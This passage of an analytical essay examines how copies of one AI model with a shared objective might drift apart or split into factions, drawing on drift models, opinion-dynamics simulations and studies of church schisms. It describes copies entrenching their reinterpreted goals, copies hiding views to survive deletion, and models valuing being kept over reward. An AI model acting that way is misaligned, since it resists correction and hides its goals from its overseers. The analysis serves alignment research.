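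De Blanc tried a solution on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The program looks for a translation between the old and new models of the corridor that lets each predict the other's results as accurately as possible. The best translation matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and matched the new middle position to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half. Under this translation, the agent's goal became standing at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

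The program started from a random point and made small improvements until no small change helped, and it found several different translations this way. De Blanc took the best result from ten runs. If a thousand copies each ran such a search once, some might get stuck on different translations and so end up with different goals without having changed their minds.

The copies can avoid this by using one translation. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could define the goal in one ontology and have it automatically translated into all the others before switching the agent on. Copies started afterwards would all inherit the result. This isn't possible when nobody has anticipated the new concepts. In the valley, a groundwater survey might show that the river depends on water from under the hills. Copies that read the survey might then treat the whole drainage basin as the valley, while copies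 that work from the land registry keep to the valley floor. If the operators sent the survey to every copy, the result would probably be joint drift, or perhaps just learning, rather than a split, because copies with the same weights would tend to redraw the boundary the same way.

De Blanc also considers defining the goal entirely by the agent's own inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the agent's theories change. He finds this unsatisfactory, partly because the agent might manipulate its inputs instead of changing the world. Another drawback for a population is that every copy has its own inputs. Wei Dai lists goals of this type among the ways to build a selfish agent, so resolving an ontological crisis this way could make the goal indexical.

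### Reflection and the order of arguments

A copy may also reinterpret its objective just by thinking about it. Long tasks teach a model to move between goals and subgoals. When it finishes sorting the flood records, it has to remember what larger plan the sorting was for. Nothing obvious stops it from going further and asking why it is following the authority's order in the first place. It can't look up the answer, because whatever ultimate goal it has is spread across its weights. Even a loyal copy has reason to ask, since an agent that misunderstands its goal will serve it badly.

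Training discourages reasoning that leads a model to abandon its task halfway, because the model then gets a low score. But this effect weakens once the problem stops appearing in training, so training may do little to prevent strange answers to questions that only come up later. For example, a copy that has planned embankments well might never have considered what its order would require if copies governed the whole region.

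Reflection could divide the copies because each argument they accept affects how they judge the next. Suppose one copy, thinking of extinct species, first becomes convinced that irreversible losses matter most. It then reads an argument that the valley's people are part of what the order protects. It accepts this too, but reasons that farmers can move and rebuild, so the marsh still comes first. Another copy reads the arguments in the opposite order. By the time it considers irreversible losses, it already counts the farming community as part of the valley, and it concludes that the community would never re-form once scattered. The two copies now favor opposite plans, even though they accepted the same two arguments.

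The copies' tendency to protect their current goals from change (goal-content integrity) could then make the difference permanent, for example if each copy leaves its future self a note with an instruction not to reopen the question.

On the other hand, identical models given similar problems tend to have similar thoughts, so reflection could just as easily change most copies at once. A copy that reaches a persuasive conclusion about the objective can send it to the rest, and a major news story could prompt the same thought in all of them on the same day. Tests may not reveal such a change in advance, because copies in use can think for longer than they did in any test. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that all sufficiently ambitious reflection might end in similar behaviour, whatever values it starts from. If so, differences due to the order in which copies consider arguments would disappear with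 enough thought, although copies that act before then could still do damage. A lasting split requires copies to reflect separately, on different material, and to settle on their answers before they compare them.

### One goal and different facts

Copies can agree on their goal and what it means but disagree about how to achieve it. Suppose two copies both want as much marsh as possible in ten years. Flooding the lower fields this spring will produce 100 hectares if an old bank upstream holds and none if it fails. Digging a ditch instead will produce 60 hectares either way. Flooding is better only if the bank has more than a 60% chance of holding. One copy has read the engineer's report and puts the chance at 70%, so it opens the sluice to flood the fields. The other has read the repair log and puts the chance at 50%, so it shuts the sluice.

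The obvious remedy is to exchange documents. The copies have the same weights, so they should make roughly the same estimate from the same evidence, and none has a reason to deceive another that wants the same outcome. Simulations in *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* give this some support. The simulated researchers were searching for a true answer, and each influenced others whose views were within a certain distance of its own. When that distance was large, they almost always reached a single consensus close to the truth. A smaller distance made separate clusters more likely, though adding random movement reduced the number of clusters and brought the researchers' views closer to the truth.

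This remedy can fail when the evidence doesn't fit in one context window or when the fields will flood before anyone has read it. Mistrust is a more serious obstacle. Because copies can't directly inspect one another's goals, one may mistake an honest disagreement about the bank for a change in the other's goal. If the first copy decides that the second has secretly begun to favor the farms, it will dismiss the repair log as propaganda, and more evidence won't help. A factual dispute can therefore create suspicion that splits the copies into factions.

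### Copies that spread at different rates

Selection can shift the mix of views in a population even if no copy changes its mind. Operators will probably give new copies the notes of the most productive old ones, or train forks on those copies' work. Suppose ten of the thousand copies read the order as protecting the farms, and each week such copies multiply 10% faster than the rest. The odds that a random copy holds this reading start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 a week, so they are even after about 48 weeks and 99 to 1 after about 96.

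One reading replaces the other, so the copies drift together. Two groups would persist only if selection favoured different readings in different places. For example, the lease office might promote copies that please farmers while the marsh office promotes copies that please conservationists. If each office then used only its own notes, the groups could grow apart for as long as the arrangement lasted.

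Redwood Research also warns that developers who remove models that openly chase rewards may be left with models that care more about being kept, including some that will sacrifice reward to avoid removal. In the valley, deleting every copy that argues openly for the farms would reduce open disagreement, but any copies that quietly favour the farms would survive, so the division could remain.

Selection needs differences that new copies can inherit, and operators have much more control over these than nature has over genes. Copies with the same weights can pass on only their notes. Selection also needs the differences to affect success. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that values would mostly stop outcompeting one another if AI systems pursued instrumental goals equally well whatever their final goals. If farm-minded and marsh-minded copies draft equally good leases, then judging them by their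 leases favours neither. But it will be hard to keep success independent of values in an office whose main task is to decide between wildlife and farmland.

### A simple model of drift

A simple model helps to show which of these pressures would produce factions. Let a number *x* represent how a copy reads its objective. Zero is the original reading, positive numbers lean towards the farms, and negative numbers lean towards the wildlife. Each day, every copy's reading moves by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. (The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from any experiment.)

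Random steps partly cancel out, so without correction the population's spread (its standard deviation) grows with the square root of time. After *t* steps it is 0.1√*t*, or 1.0 after 100 steps.

Now suppose each copy rereads its written order every day and corrects a tenth of its deviation from the original reading. If *e* is the day's random step, then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9*x*ₜ + *e*ₜ.

The variance, which is the square of the spread, settles at the value *v* that satisfies *v* = 0.81*v* + 0.01. That gives *v* ≈ 0.053 and a spread of about 0.23. The spread gets most of the way to 0.23 in ten steps and then stays near it indefinitely, so a modest correction is enough to limit the spread if the copies keep making it.

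Resets have a similar effect. If the operators replace every copy after ten steps, the spread can't exceed 0.1√10, or about 0.32. If they stagger the resets so that copies of every age from one to ten steps are working at once, the overall spread is about 0.23, about the same as with the daily correction.

Rereading the order helps only if it moves a copy back towards the original meaning. A copy that has come to understand "valley" as "farms" will reread the order, conclude that its plans comply, and correct nothing. Resets work even on such a copy, but they also remove everything useful it has learned.

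Copies might instead correct themselves by consulting one another. Suppose each moves a tenth of the way towards the group's average every day. The spread around the average again settles near 0.23, but nothing corrects the average itself. The copies' adjustments towards it cancel out, so it moves by the average of their random steps. Xiao, Boyd and Kim (2007), in *Distributed Average Consensus with Least-Mean-Square Deviation*, study this kind of noisy averaging for parallel processors and mobile robots. They measure the quality of a consensus by how far its members deviate from the average, so a group can score well even while its average drifts.

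In a large population with independent steps, the wandering is slow. The average of a thousand copies moves about 0.003 a day, which adds up to about 0.03 after 100 days. It would take around 100,000 days to move a typical distance of 1.0. But the steps are unlikely to be independent. *Feedback Loops in Opinion Dynamics of Agent-Based Models with Multiplicative Noise* points out that outside events influence all or most members of a population, so their random movements are correlated. Suppose a quarter of the variance in each step comes from news that every copy reads. The typical results after 100 steps are then very different:

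| What corrects the copies | Spread around their average | Distance of the average from the original reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 10% pull towards the fixed text | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Resets every 10 steps, just before a reset | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 10% pull towards the group average | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The copies that consult one another agree as closely as the copies that consult the text, but their average has typically moved more than four times as far. An operator who measured only disagreement couldn't tell the two groups apart.

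A steady push in one direction makes the difference even larger. If the work moves every copy 0.02 a day towards the farms, a group that corrects itself only towards its own average will move 2.0 in 100 days. Either the daily pull towards the text or resets every ten days would limit the shift to about 0.2.

None of these arrangements produces factions. Many independent random steps add up to a bell-shaped distribution, with most copies near the middle and fewer towards the edges. Any line dividing the copies into two sides would be arbitrary. Two distinct groups form only if something keeps some of the copies apart from the rest.

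Copies given the same objective could split into groups if they reread different summaries of it. Suppose the lease copies reread a summary of their order whose meaning lies at +0.5, and the marsh copies reread one at −0.5. Each group will settle around its own summary with a standard deviation of 0.23. Two bell curves of equal size and width form two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which is 0.46 here. A gap of 1.0 therefore produces two clearly separate groups, even if the copies never exchange a message. This might happen simply because the operators gave each office a shorter version of the order to save space.

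### When copies listen only to those who agree

Groups can also form without different texts, if agents ignore others whose views are too far from their own. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, built a model of this process, and researchers now call the rule bounded confidence. Each agent has an opinion between 0 and 1, and at every step two randomly chosen agents meet. If their opinions *x* and *x′* differ by less than a tolerance *d*, both adjust:

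*x* → *x* + μ(*x′* − *x*)

*x′* → *x′* + μ(*x* − *x′*)

The coupling μ, a number between 0 and 0.5, sets how far each agent's opinion moves towards the other's. With *d* = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, agents at 0.40 and 0.50 both move to 0.45, while agents at 0.40 and 0.70 stay where they are. Experimenters can measure coupling in language models directly.

In the simulations, the agents start out evenly spread across the scale, so any two can influence each other through a chain of intermediate agents. But wherever opinions happen to be slightly more crowded, nearby agents shift their opinions toward that region, and the space between the crowded regions empties. The agents end up in narrow clusters too far apart to interact.

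The number of clusters depends mainly on the tolerance, *d*. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues found a single cluster when *d* was above 0.3. At lower tolerances, the number was roughly 1/(2*d*), rounded down, because each cluster draws in agents from a distance of about *d* on either side. A tolerance of 0.2 gives about two clusters, and 0.1 gives about five. The coupling μ mostly affects how long the clusters take to form.

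Deffuant and colleagues stress that clusters form even when agents have no conflicting private interests and no differences in experience, which makes the model relevant to copies with one goal. In another version, agents held yes-or-no opinions on many subjects and listened only to agents who shared enough of those opinions. The clusters' opinions turned out to be unrelated rather than opposite, so this process can divide a population without producing two camps that disagree about everything.

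These simulated agents start with every possible opinion, whereas fresh copies of an AI start close together. If all the copies are within the tolerance of one another, the rule only brings them closer. Mäs, Flache and Helbing (2010), in *Individualization as Driving Force of Clustering Phenomena in Humans*, note that the standard model produces no diversity when everyone starts in agreement, so something else has to spread the copies out first. If they worked in isolation for 100 steps of the drift model and then began to talk, with a tolerance of 0.3 on that scale, they would probably gather into several clusters. Copies that talked from the start would have little chance to separate.

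Tolerance may also shrink with experience. Weisbuch and colleagues tested agents that grew more certain of their opinions as they exchanged them, and so listened to a narrower range of others. In one run, the agents started with a tolerance of 0.5, which would normally lead to consensus. They moved towards one another at first, but most then settled into two clusters near 0.42 and 0.60, with many outliers. Copies of an AI could come close to agreement and then stop listening before reaching it.

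### How long the clusters last

A few more tolerant agents can merge the clusters. Weisbuch and colleagues mixed 192 agents with a tolerance of 0.2 and eight with a tolerance of 0.4. Two large clusters formed, but the eight more tolerant agents kept meeting agents from both and slowly drew the clusters together. The clusters merged after an average of about 60 meetings per agent.

Occasional contact has the same effect. In *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016) gave every agent a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking a distant agent's opinion into account, which was enough to bring the whole population to consensus. They used a related rule by Hegselmann and Krause, in which an agent moves to the average of everyone within its tolerance instead of meeting one other agent at a time.

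Even small random changes of opinion can reunite a divided population. Su, Chen and Hong (2015), in *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, proved that if each random change is at most half the tolerance, all agents eventually come within the tolerance of one another and stay there. Once they are that close, they all compute the same average, and each random change moves an agent at most half the tolerance from it, so no two agents can end up further apart than the tolerance. Larger random changes keep breaking up the agreement.

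The proof doesn't guarantee that the agents will reunite soon. It relies on a run of lucky steps in which agents at both ends move towards the middle together, and this becomes extremely unlikely as the number of agents grows. In a simulation with only 20 agents, three clusters did merge into one. The random changes that reunite the agents then make them drift together. Su and colleagues also proved that the united group will wander across the entire range of opinion, reaching both ends infinitely often.

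Clusters last only if something keeps renewing them. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues found that clusters survived occasional contact if agents also had a 10% chance at each step of switching to a random opinion, so that every cluster lost some members and gained others. When the chance was 50%, the clusters dissolved. They compare this switching to staff turnover, where new employees' opinions are unrelated to those of the people they replace. Resets are also turnover, but each fresh copy starts with the original reading. Resets would therefore add members only to clusters near that reading, and distant clusters would shrink.

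Mäs and colleagues produced clusters from complete agreement by making each agent's random changes of opinion larger when more of the others held similar opinions. They based this rule on people's desire to be unique. Their 100 agents all started at the midpoint, and at moderate settings they broke into clusters that sometimes merged and split again. Copies of an AI have no obvious need to be unique, but operators could create a similar effect by rewarding each copy for proposals that the others haven't made.

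Lasting division is more likely to come from a permanent difference in what the copies start from or return to. *Robust Fragmentation Modeling of Hegselmann-Krause-Type Dynamics* (2017) finds that bounded confidence produces clusters that survive random noise when agents have different fixed prejudices, but not when they all have the same one. For copies, such a prejudice could be a file of local instructions that those in one office reread every morning and those in the other never see.

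## Historical studies of religious schism

Churches provide a long record of separate groups reading the same text, although their members start out far less alike than copies of an AI. Protestant denominations, the national organisations to which local congregations belong, have divided repeatedly even though they all use the Bible and many share a founder or creed with their closest rivals. Nearly all of them contain some disagreement at any time, so historians and sociologists have had to explain why only some split, and why they split when they do.

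### Doctrine and social division

The American theologian Niebuhr (1929) argued in *Social Sources of Denominationalism* that churches divide along existing social lines, such as class, race, nationality and region. Members who leave a church usually give a doctrinal reason, but Niebuhr called it "artificial and fruitless" to distinguish churches mainly by their doctrines. According to Ammerman's summary of his argument in *Schism* (1987), the poor form their own sects because they want emotional worship and the promise of a coming new age, which established, well-to-do believers have little need for.

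Social position can also affect how people read a shared text. First Things' *Social Sources of Denominationalism* recounts Niebuhr's example of German peasants who took Luther's movement as an appeal to the Sermon on the Mount as well as to Paul's theology. The Protestant authorities agreed that the Sermon called for meekness, but they asked it only of subjects. Rulers could keep punishing people under the stricter code of the Old Testament.

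Belonging to one church did not end social divisions either. First Things' *Race in the American Church* quotes Niebuhr on the early nineteenth century, when black and white Americans often attended the same services and took communion together, though not as equals.

The essayist who recounts the peasants' story admires the book but thinks Niebuhr "altogether too much the sociologist". The essayist argues that nobody can isolate society from religion and politics, so nobody can show that society is the cause and religion the effect. This is a fair objection to treating doctrine as a disguise for class, but it doesn't affect the observation that churches often split along social lines.

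A bigger difficulty is explaining when schisms happen, because social divisions can last for generations without splitting a church. The sociologist John Wilson suggested in 1971 that schism becomes likely when such a division becomes salient inside a denomination. Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, reply that every denomination probably has some members who disagree about values, so a theory has to identify the conditions that allow them to organise and leave. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge had given part of the answer in 1985 by stressing the activists who build coalitions around a dormant social division.

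Ammerman describes one such coalition in Baptist Standard's *How denominations split* (2019). In the 1980s, conservatives in the Southern Baptist Convention insisted that the Bible contained no errors and disapproved of the growing number of ordained women. Their moderate opponents were more likely to come from cities and to favour women's and minority rights, while the conservatives were more likely to have moved to a city from the countryside and were somewhat less well-off. Ammerman thinks such different groups can coexist for a long time in a large denomination until an organised movement forces a decision. The conservatives replaced the members of the governing boards and then the staff, and some moderates left and set up their own organisations.

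### A century of American denominations

Sutton and Chaves tested explanations of this kind on the histories of 178 American Protestant denominations between 1890 and 1990. Their sample includes nearly every Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denomination that had at least 1,000 members at some point. They defined a schism as the creation of a new national organisation that wins over some of a denomination's existing congregations, and counted 68.

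Sutton and Chaves treated each year in the life of each denomination as a separate observation and estimated a hazard rate, which is the rate at which an event happens among those still at risk of it. For example, if 1,000 denominations exist for a year and eight of them split, the hazard rate is 0.008 a year. They used this measure because some denominations existed for the whole century and others for only a few years, so comparing the share that ever split would be misleading. A denomination that disappeared in a merger stopped counting as at risk, and 51 disappeared this way before having a schism. The average rate was about 0.0076 a year, or one schism for every 130 years of a denomination's life.

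The next step, called an event-history model, estimates how this rate changes with a denomination's circumstances. The final model is

ln *r* = −6.180 − 0.451 ln *T* + *S*(−1.653 + 0.556 ln *T*) + 0.435 ln *M* − 1.225 *L*

where *r* is the yearly rate of schism and *T* is the number of years since the denomination's last founding, merger or schism. *S* is 1 if that event was a schism and 0 otherwise. *M* is the number of members in thousands, and *L* is 1 if the denomination belonged to the liberal federation of churches now called the National Council of Churches.

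One year after a founding or merger, ln *T* is zero, so the rate for a denomination with 1,000 members outside the federation is *e*^−6.180, or about 0.0021. One year after a schism, it is *e*^−7.833, or about 0.0004. The first rate is about five times the second. Both are lower than the average because the denomination in this calculation is so small. With 100,000 members, the rates are about seven times higher:

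| Years since the event | Schisms a year per 1,000 denominations, after a founding or merger | The same, after a schism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Added up, the yearly rates imply that about 12% of such denominations would split in the 20 years after a founding or merger, compared with about 7% in the 20 years after a schism.

Sutton and Chaves suggest that the difference disappears after about 20 years because it lasts only one generation of adults. People who resent a new national organisation may break away from it, but if they stay, their children grow up seeing it as normal. After a schism, each side has lost its main opponents, and the leaders on each side may have learned to avoid controversial initiatives.

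These estimates are much less precise than they look in the equation. Given the standard error on the schism coefficient, the fivefold ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 22. The model gives good evidence that new denominations are prone to splitting, but little that merged ones are. When Sutton and Chaves gave mergers separate terms in the model, the estimated rate just after a merger was less than a quarter of the rate just after a founding, the opposite of what they had predicted. But the estimate was also compatible with a rate nearly three times that after a founding, so they concluded that the two rates did not differ and combined the terms.

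Size had a clearer effect. The coefficient of 0.435 means that doubling a denomination's membership raises its rate of schism by about 35% (2^0.435 ≈ 1.35). Larger denominations may contain more varied people, or their leaders may find it harder to control so many congregations. Sutton and Chaves couldn't tell which. Denominations with a distinctive ethnic identity, which were presumably more uniform, split somewhat less often than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

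Denominations in the liberal federation had a schism rate about 70% lower than those outside it. Belonging to a conservative federation made no detectable difference, so Sutton and Chaves attribute the lower rate to a theological commitment to tolerating differences. However, they did not measure tolerance, and denominations that were already good at getting along with others may have been more willing to join.

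Many other plausible influences had no detectable effect. Schisms were no more frequent after wars, during periods of high immigration, or when Protestant churches as a whole had more members. A denomination was also no more likely to split when others had done so in the previous five years. By contrast, Ammerman reports that David Barrett, in a 1968 survey of six thousand religious movements in Africa, found schism more likely where neighbouring peoples already had independent churches, and where people could read the scriptures in their own language. Nearly all American Protestants could read the Bible for themselves, and they had seen so many schisms by 1890 that a few more may not have mattered.

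The form of church government made no detectable difference either. Some denominations have bishops, others have a hierarchy of elected assemblies, and in others each congregation governs itself. Sutton and Chaves had expected central control over property and clergy careers to discourage congregations from leaving. They also expected, but didn't find, fewer schisms in denominations that trained clergy in their own seminaries. With so few schisms to analyse, they could easily have missed real effects. Their estimate for bishops is compatible with anything from 70% fewer schisms to about 50% more.

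The sample also leaves out the most centralised churches, including the Catholic and Episcopal churches. Sutton and Chaves think including them would probably have shown that central authority reduces schism. Pentecostals and most of the conservative denominations outside the four families are missing too. Membership figures were often several years apart, so Sutton and Chaves estimated membership for the years between. They had no direct measure of how much the members of a denomination disagreed about doctrine, so the study can't show that doctrine was unimportant.

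### Whether enforcement prevents or provokes schism

Sutton and Chaves conclude that denominations split mainly because some members resist national leaders' attempts to consolidate power. Leaders do this when they found or merge organisations, tighten control over existing agencies, or force congregations to follow a national policy. The model doesn't include attempts to impose a policy, and the agency changes it does include had no detectable effect, so the argument about agencies and policies depends on historical examples. In 1848, for example, the Plymouth Brethren divided over who could take communion together, after the movement's growth had created pressure for a uniform rule. In 1915, an attempt to tighten control of a publishing board split the National Baptist Convention.

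Sutton and Chaves's most detailed example is the Methodist Episcopal Church, whose members had disagreed about slavery since its founding in 1784. Under a compromise of 1816, a slaveholder could hold church office only if the law of his state prevented him from freeing the people he enslaved. James Andrew, a bishop in Georgia, later became a slaveholder by inheritance and marriage. Georgia law did not allow him to free anyone, so he had not broken the rule, but in 1844 the General Conference, the church's national legislature, tried to remove him. The southern delegates responded by forming a separate church. They argue that the attempt to settle a sixty-year-old disagreement by authority finally caused the split.

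Earlier events in the same church complicate this interpretation. For years, its leaders had used their authority against abolitionists. The General Conference censured two abolitionist ministers in 1836, and bishops let people keep church positions only if they stayed silent about slavery. These measures failed, and in the early 1840s some abolitionists left to found the Wesleyan Methodist Church, while several northern regional conferences began to oppose slavery openly. By the time the General Conference acted against Andrew, its leaders expected the church to divide whatever they did. On this view, the church split because its leaders had been unable to suppress the dispute.

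The Baptists split in a similar way. Their congregations governed themselves, so both sides put their demands to the national missionary societies, whose leaders could do little more than refuse people posts. The leaders replaced an abolitionist board member, Elon Galusha, with a slaveholder, but the agitation continued. In 1844, southern associations demanded that the societies appoint slaveholders as missionaries. The societies refused, and the southerners left.

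Two other large churches whose members disagreed about slavery avoided a national split over it before the Civil War. In the Protestant Episcopal Church, bishops formed an upper house that had to approve the lower house's decisions, and they could deal with complaints privately. After a mob wrecked the New York church of Peter Williams, a black abolitionist priest, in 1834, his bishop told him to resign from the American Anti-Slavery Society and publish his resignation. The minutes of the church's General Convention record no petition about slavery between its founding and the war.

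The Disciples of Christ had no bishops, but a few people held most of the power. Alexander Campbell, the last surviving founder, edited an influential magazine and ridiculed abolitionists who wrote to it. In 1858 Isaac Errett, secretary of the missionary society, refused to fund the preacher Pardee Butler unless Butler kept quiet about slavery. Butler and his supporters eventually left, but they were a small group.

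Formal church government doesn't explain these outcomes. The Methodists and the Episcopalians both had bishops, and the Baptists and the Disciples both had self-governing congregations, yet one church of each kind split and the other didn't. This is consistent with Sutton and Chaves, who found no effect of church government. A more likely explanation is how easily members could challenge their leaders in practice. Methodist bishops answered to an elected conference that accepted petitions and appointed committees with members from both sides, so each attempt to silence the abolitionists gave them another chance to protest.

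The comparison has obvious weaknesses. It covers only four churches, and the two that split had a larger share of their congregations in slaveholding states. It also omits the Presbyterians, who divided in 1837 for reasons historians still dispute. But it suggests why enforcement could have opposite effects. Leaders whose authority few members questioned could isolate dissenters before they organised. The Methodist General Conference, however, acted against southerners who already had their own regional leaders and congregations and could therefore leave together.

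Ammerman similarly sees danger at both extremes, because a hierarchy may be too rigid to tolerate differences and a loosely governed church gives dissidents independent positions from which to organise. Sutton and Chaves's result for the liberal federation suggests that a group can also stay united by enforcing less.

Suppression also did not resolve the disagreement. When an Episcopal bishop published a biblical defence of slavery, another bishop and his clergy protested in a letter with more than a hundred signatures. The leaders of both undivided churches kept the peace by accommodating slaveholders and silencing their critics, so a church's unity did not show that it had interpreted its principles correctly.

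### The United Methodist departures

The largest recent case is the United Methodist Church, formed by the merger of two denominations in 1968. In 2019, a special session of its General Conference voted narrowly to strengthen the penalties for breaking its bans on same-sex marriage and gay clergy. It also gave American congregations until the end of 2023 to leave over issues of human sexuality and keep their property, if they met certain financial obligations. Baptist News Global reports that people expected this exit to serve churches that supported gay members. Ammerman likewise advised readers of Baptist Standard to watch the roughly 800 congregations in the movement to accept gay members.

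Instead, most of the congregations that left were conservative. The Lewis Center for Church Leadership's *Disaffiliating United Methodist Churches, 2019-2023* (2024) counts 7,631 departures among the 30,541 congregations the church had in the United States in 2019. The departing congregations made up 25% of that total and had 24% of the church's American members. Christianity Today's *United Methodists Down 7,659 Churches As Exit Window Ends* (2023) gives a slightly higher count and describes the split as the largest in any American denomination since the Civil War. Most departures came in the last year before the deadline. Early in 2023, Christianity Today had reported only 1,831, or about 6% of congregations.

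For this church, with 6.4 million members, 51 years after a merger and inside the liberal federation, Sutton and Chaves's equation gives a schism rate of about 0.005 a year, which is below the average for their sample. The church's size raises the estimate considerably, but its age and its place in the federation offset most of that increase.

The departures followed regional and racial lines, as Niebuhr would have expected. The southeastern region had 35% of the congregations but half of the departures. Majority-white congregations made up 90% of the total and 97% of those that left, so about 27% of majority-white congregations left, compared with about 6% of the rest. Size made almost no difference, since median attendance was 38 both among the congregations that left and in the church as a whole.

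Older divisions may also have mattered. The southeastern and south-central regions, which accounted for 71% of the departures, cover most of the territory of the southern church that broke away over slavery and rejoined in 1939. Departures were also common in Ohio, Indiana and western Pennsylvania, where one of the two denominations that merged in 1968 had many of its members. The Lewis Center for Church Leadership says some congregations may never have fully accepted these mergers, but that establishing this would take more research. If so, resentment of a merger can last 80 years, much longer than the single generation that Sutton and Chaves proposed.

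Region can't fully explain why congregations left, since 38% left in western Pennsylvania but only 1% in eastern Pennsylvania. Regional officials had different policies on leaving, and bishops and pastors took different positions. The terms of exit also created reasons to leave that had little to do with sexuality. One layman asked where else a congregation could get property worth $1.5 million for $25,000. Others wanted to stop paying dues to the denomination, and some pastors wanted more control over their own careers.

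*Disaffiliation from the United Methodist Church in North Carolina* (Roso and Eagle, 2024) combines church records with a 2021 survey of clergy in the state, where 671 congregations left the denomination. About 72% of the clergy who later left believed that the Bible was without error, compared with 23% of those who stayed. Likewise, 71% of those who left were Republicans or leaned that way, compared with 12% of those who stayed. Theology and politics coincided so closely that figures like these can't show which caused the departures.

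After the division, the congregations that left were more uniform in their views than those that stayed. In the survey that Roso and Eagle analysed, clergy estimated their congregations' views on whether Methodist ministers should perform same-sex marriages. In 81% of the congregations that left, more than two-thirds of the members were strongly opposed. Among the congregations that stayed, 56% were mixed, 32% were mostly opposed and 11% were mostly in favour, so the same disagreement continues inside the remaining church. The Duke Religion and Social Change Lab describes the remaining congregations as more politically diverse than before, although their clergy now lean more heavily towards the Democrats. This is some evidence against Sutton and Chaves's suggestion that schism protects a denomination by making both sides more uniform.

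Many of the departures also did not count as schisms under Sutton and Chaves's definition, because the congregations did not join a new national organisation. Conservatives launched one, the Global Methodist Church, in 2022, but the Lewis Center estimates that only about half of the departing congregations joined any denomination. By contrast, the southerners who left in the 1840s moved straight into a new one.

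### Division within a shared tradition

None of the 68 schisms that Sutton and Chaves studied led a group to change its denominational family. Methodists and Lutherans who broke away still called themselves Methodists and Lutherans. Ammerman explains that a religion's central values are usually vague enough to allow different practical interpretations, so both sides can appeal to the same values. Dissenters typically accuse the leaders of corrupting the group's ideals, and so can leave the organisation without feeling that they have left the faith.

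Keeping a family name is weak evidence of continuity, since a group can keep the name after changing most of its beliefs. But people who want to claim the original purpose may value the name highly. The southerners who left in the 1840s called themselves the Methodist Episcopal Church, South. When that church joined the merger of 1939, some congregations refused to belong to a denomination with black congregations and formed the Southern Methodist Church. The conservatives of 2022 also kept the word "Methodist".

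## Surveys of dividing groups, and what carries over to AI copies

Church records show when denominations split, but seldom what ordinary members were thinking. Social psychologists have tried to find out by questioning members of dividing groups. In studies that began in the 1990s, Sani, Reicher and Todman developed a model in which schism depends on how members interpret a change to their group. Copies of an AI have no social class or childhood faith, but they do interpret changes to their instructions, so this model applies to them more readily than most explanations of church splits do.

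### From a new rule to a decision to leave

Psychologists had mostly assumed that a group has one identity that all its members share. Sani and Reicher (1998), in *When consensus fails*, object that this makes schism almost impossible to explain. In their view, members expect to agree about what the group stands for but may argue about what that is. A split becomes possible when one side's idea of the group contradicts what the other side sees as the group's identity.

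The full model has four steps:

1. Some members see a proposed new norm as a fundamental change to a central part of the group's identity.
2. They conclude that the change has subverted this identity, so that the group is no longer what it was.
3. They come to feel that they can't voice their dissent, and they stop seeing the group as a single unit, a quality that psychologists call entitativity.
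4. They form the intention to leave.

Suppose the authority in the river valley tells every copy to clear its flooding plans with the farmers' union. One marsh copy may treat this as paperwork, while another may conclude that its order to preserve the valley has become an order to serve the farmers. The rule delays both copies equally, but the model predicts a split only if enough copies interpret the rule as the second one does.

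Sani and Todman (2002), in *Should we stay or should we go?*, tested the model on 211 officials of the Church of England who opposed ordaining women as priests. The officials' answers fitted the predicted sequence.

A good fit means that the answers correlate in the way the sequence implies. In a simplified version with three steps and invented figures, believing that the Church's identity has been subverted has a correlation of 0.6 with feeling unheard, which has a correlation of 0.5 with wanting to leave. If the belief makes people want to leave only by making them feel unheard, its correlation with wanting to leave should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. But the reverse sequence implies the same number, so answers collected at one time can't show which came first. An official who had already decided to leave might start to notice how little anyone listened, and then conclude that the Church had lost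 its identity.

Every official in the sample opposed the change, so the study also can't show whether supporters thought the opponents were the ones subverting the Church. And it measured intentions, which people don't always act on.

Supporting a schism also differs from intending to leave. Wagoner, Barreto and Rinella (2019), in *When "we" leave "them"*, note that earlier researchers had mostly asked people about leaving as individuals. In a study of 284 people, they found that a schism has two components, the subgroup's exit and the formation of a new group. In a second study, of 261 people, they found that support for schism and the intention to leave individually have different psychological predictors. If 400 copies in the valley each stopped work, the authority would have an outage, but a schism would require them to keep working together on their own version of the plan.

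### Whether a hearing keeps dissenters in

Two years before the survey, Sani and Reicher (2000), in *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, analysed a video and a booklet from a rally held by Forward in Faith, a Church of England group opposed to women priests. The material presented women priests as changing the essence of the Church by altering its doctrine and dividing it from other Christians. Whether opponents would stay and fight or leave depended on whether they expected a chance to argue their case within the Church.

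In the 2002 model, the chance of a hearing decides what people do after they conclude that the group has lost its identity. In the later model, that conclusion makes them feel unheard. If a hearing has its own effect, leaders can use it to prevent a split by keeping dissenters who still reject the change, but it may do little if feeling unheard is just a result of rejecting the change.

Experiments favour the first possibility. *Threat and reactions to violated expectations in groups* (2023), a review of research on how people respond when fellow members break a group's norms, describes one in which 147 people from a liberal university saw a fake post on its Facebook page. In the post, a university senator either made xenophobic statements or argued for tolerance. Some participants also saw replies from other members, which objected to the post when it was xenophobic. The xenophobic post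 made people more inclined to leave the page only if they saw no such replies. The replies did not change how far people thought the senator had undermined the university's identity, so people could believe that somebody was subverting the group and still stay, as long as others agreed with them.

Leaving a Facebook page takes almost no effort, and support from fellow members differs from being heard by leaders. The researchers think control is what matters in both cases, because people are more likely to leave when they doubt they can influence what the group becomes.

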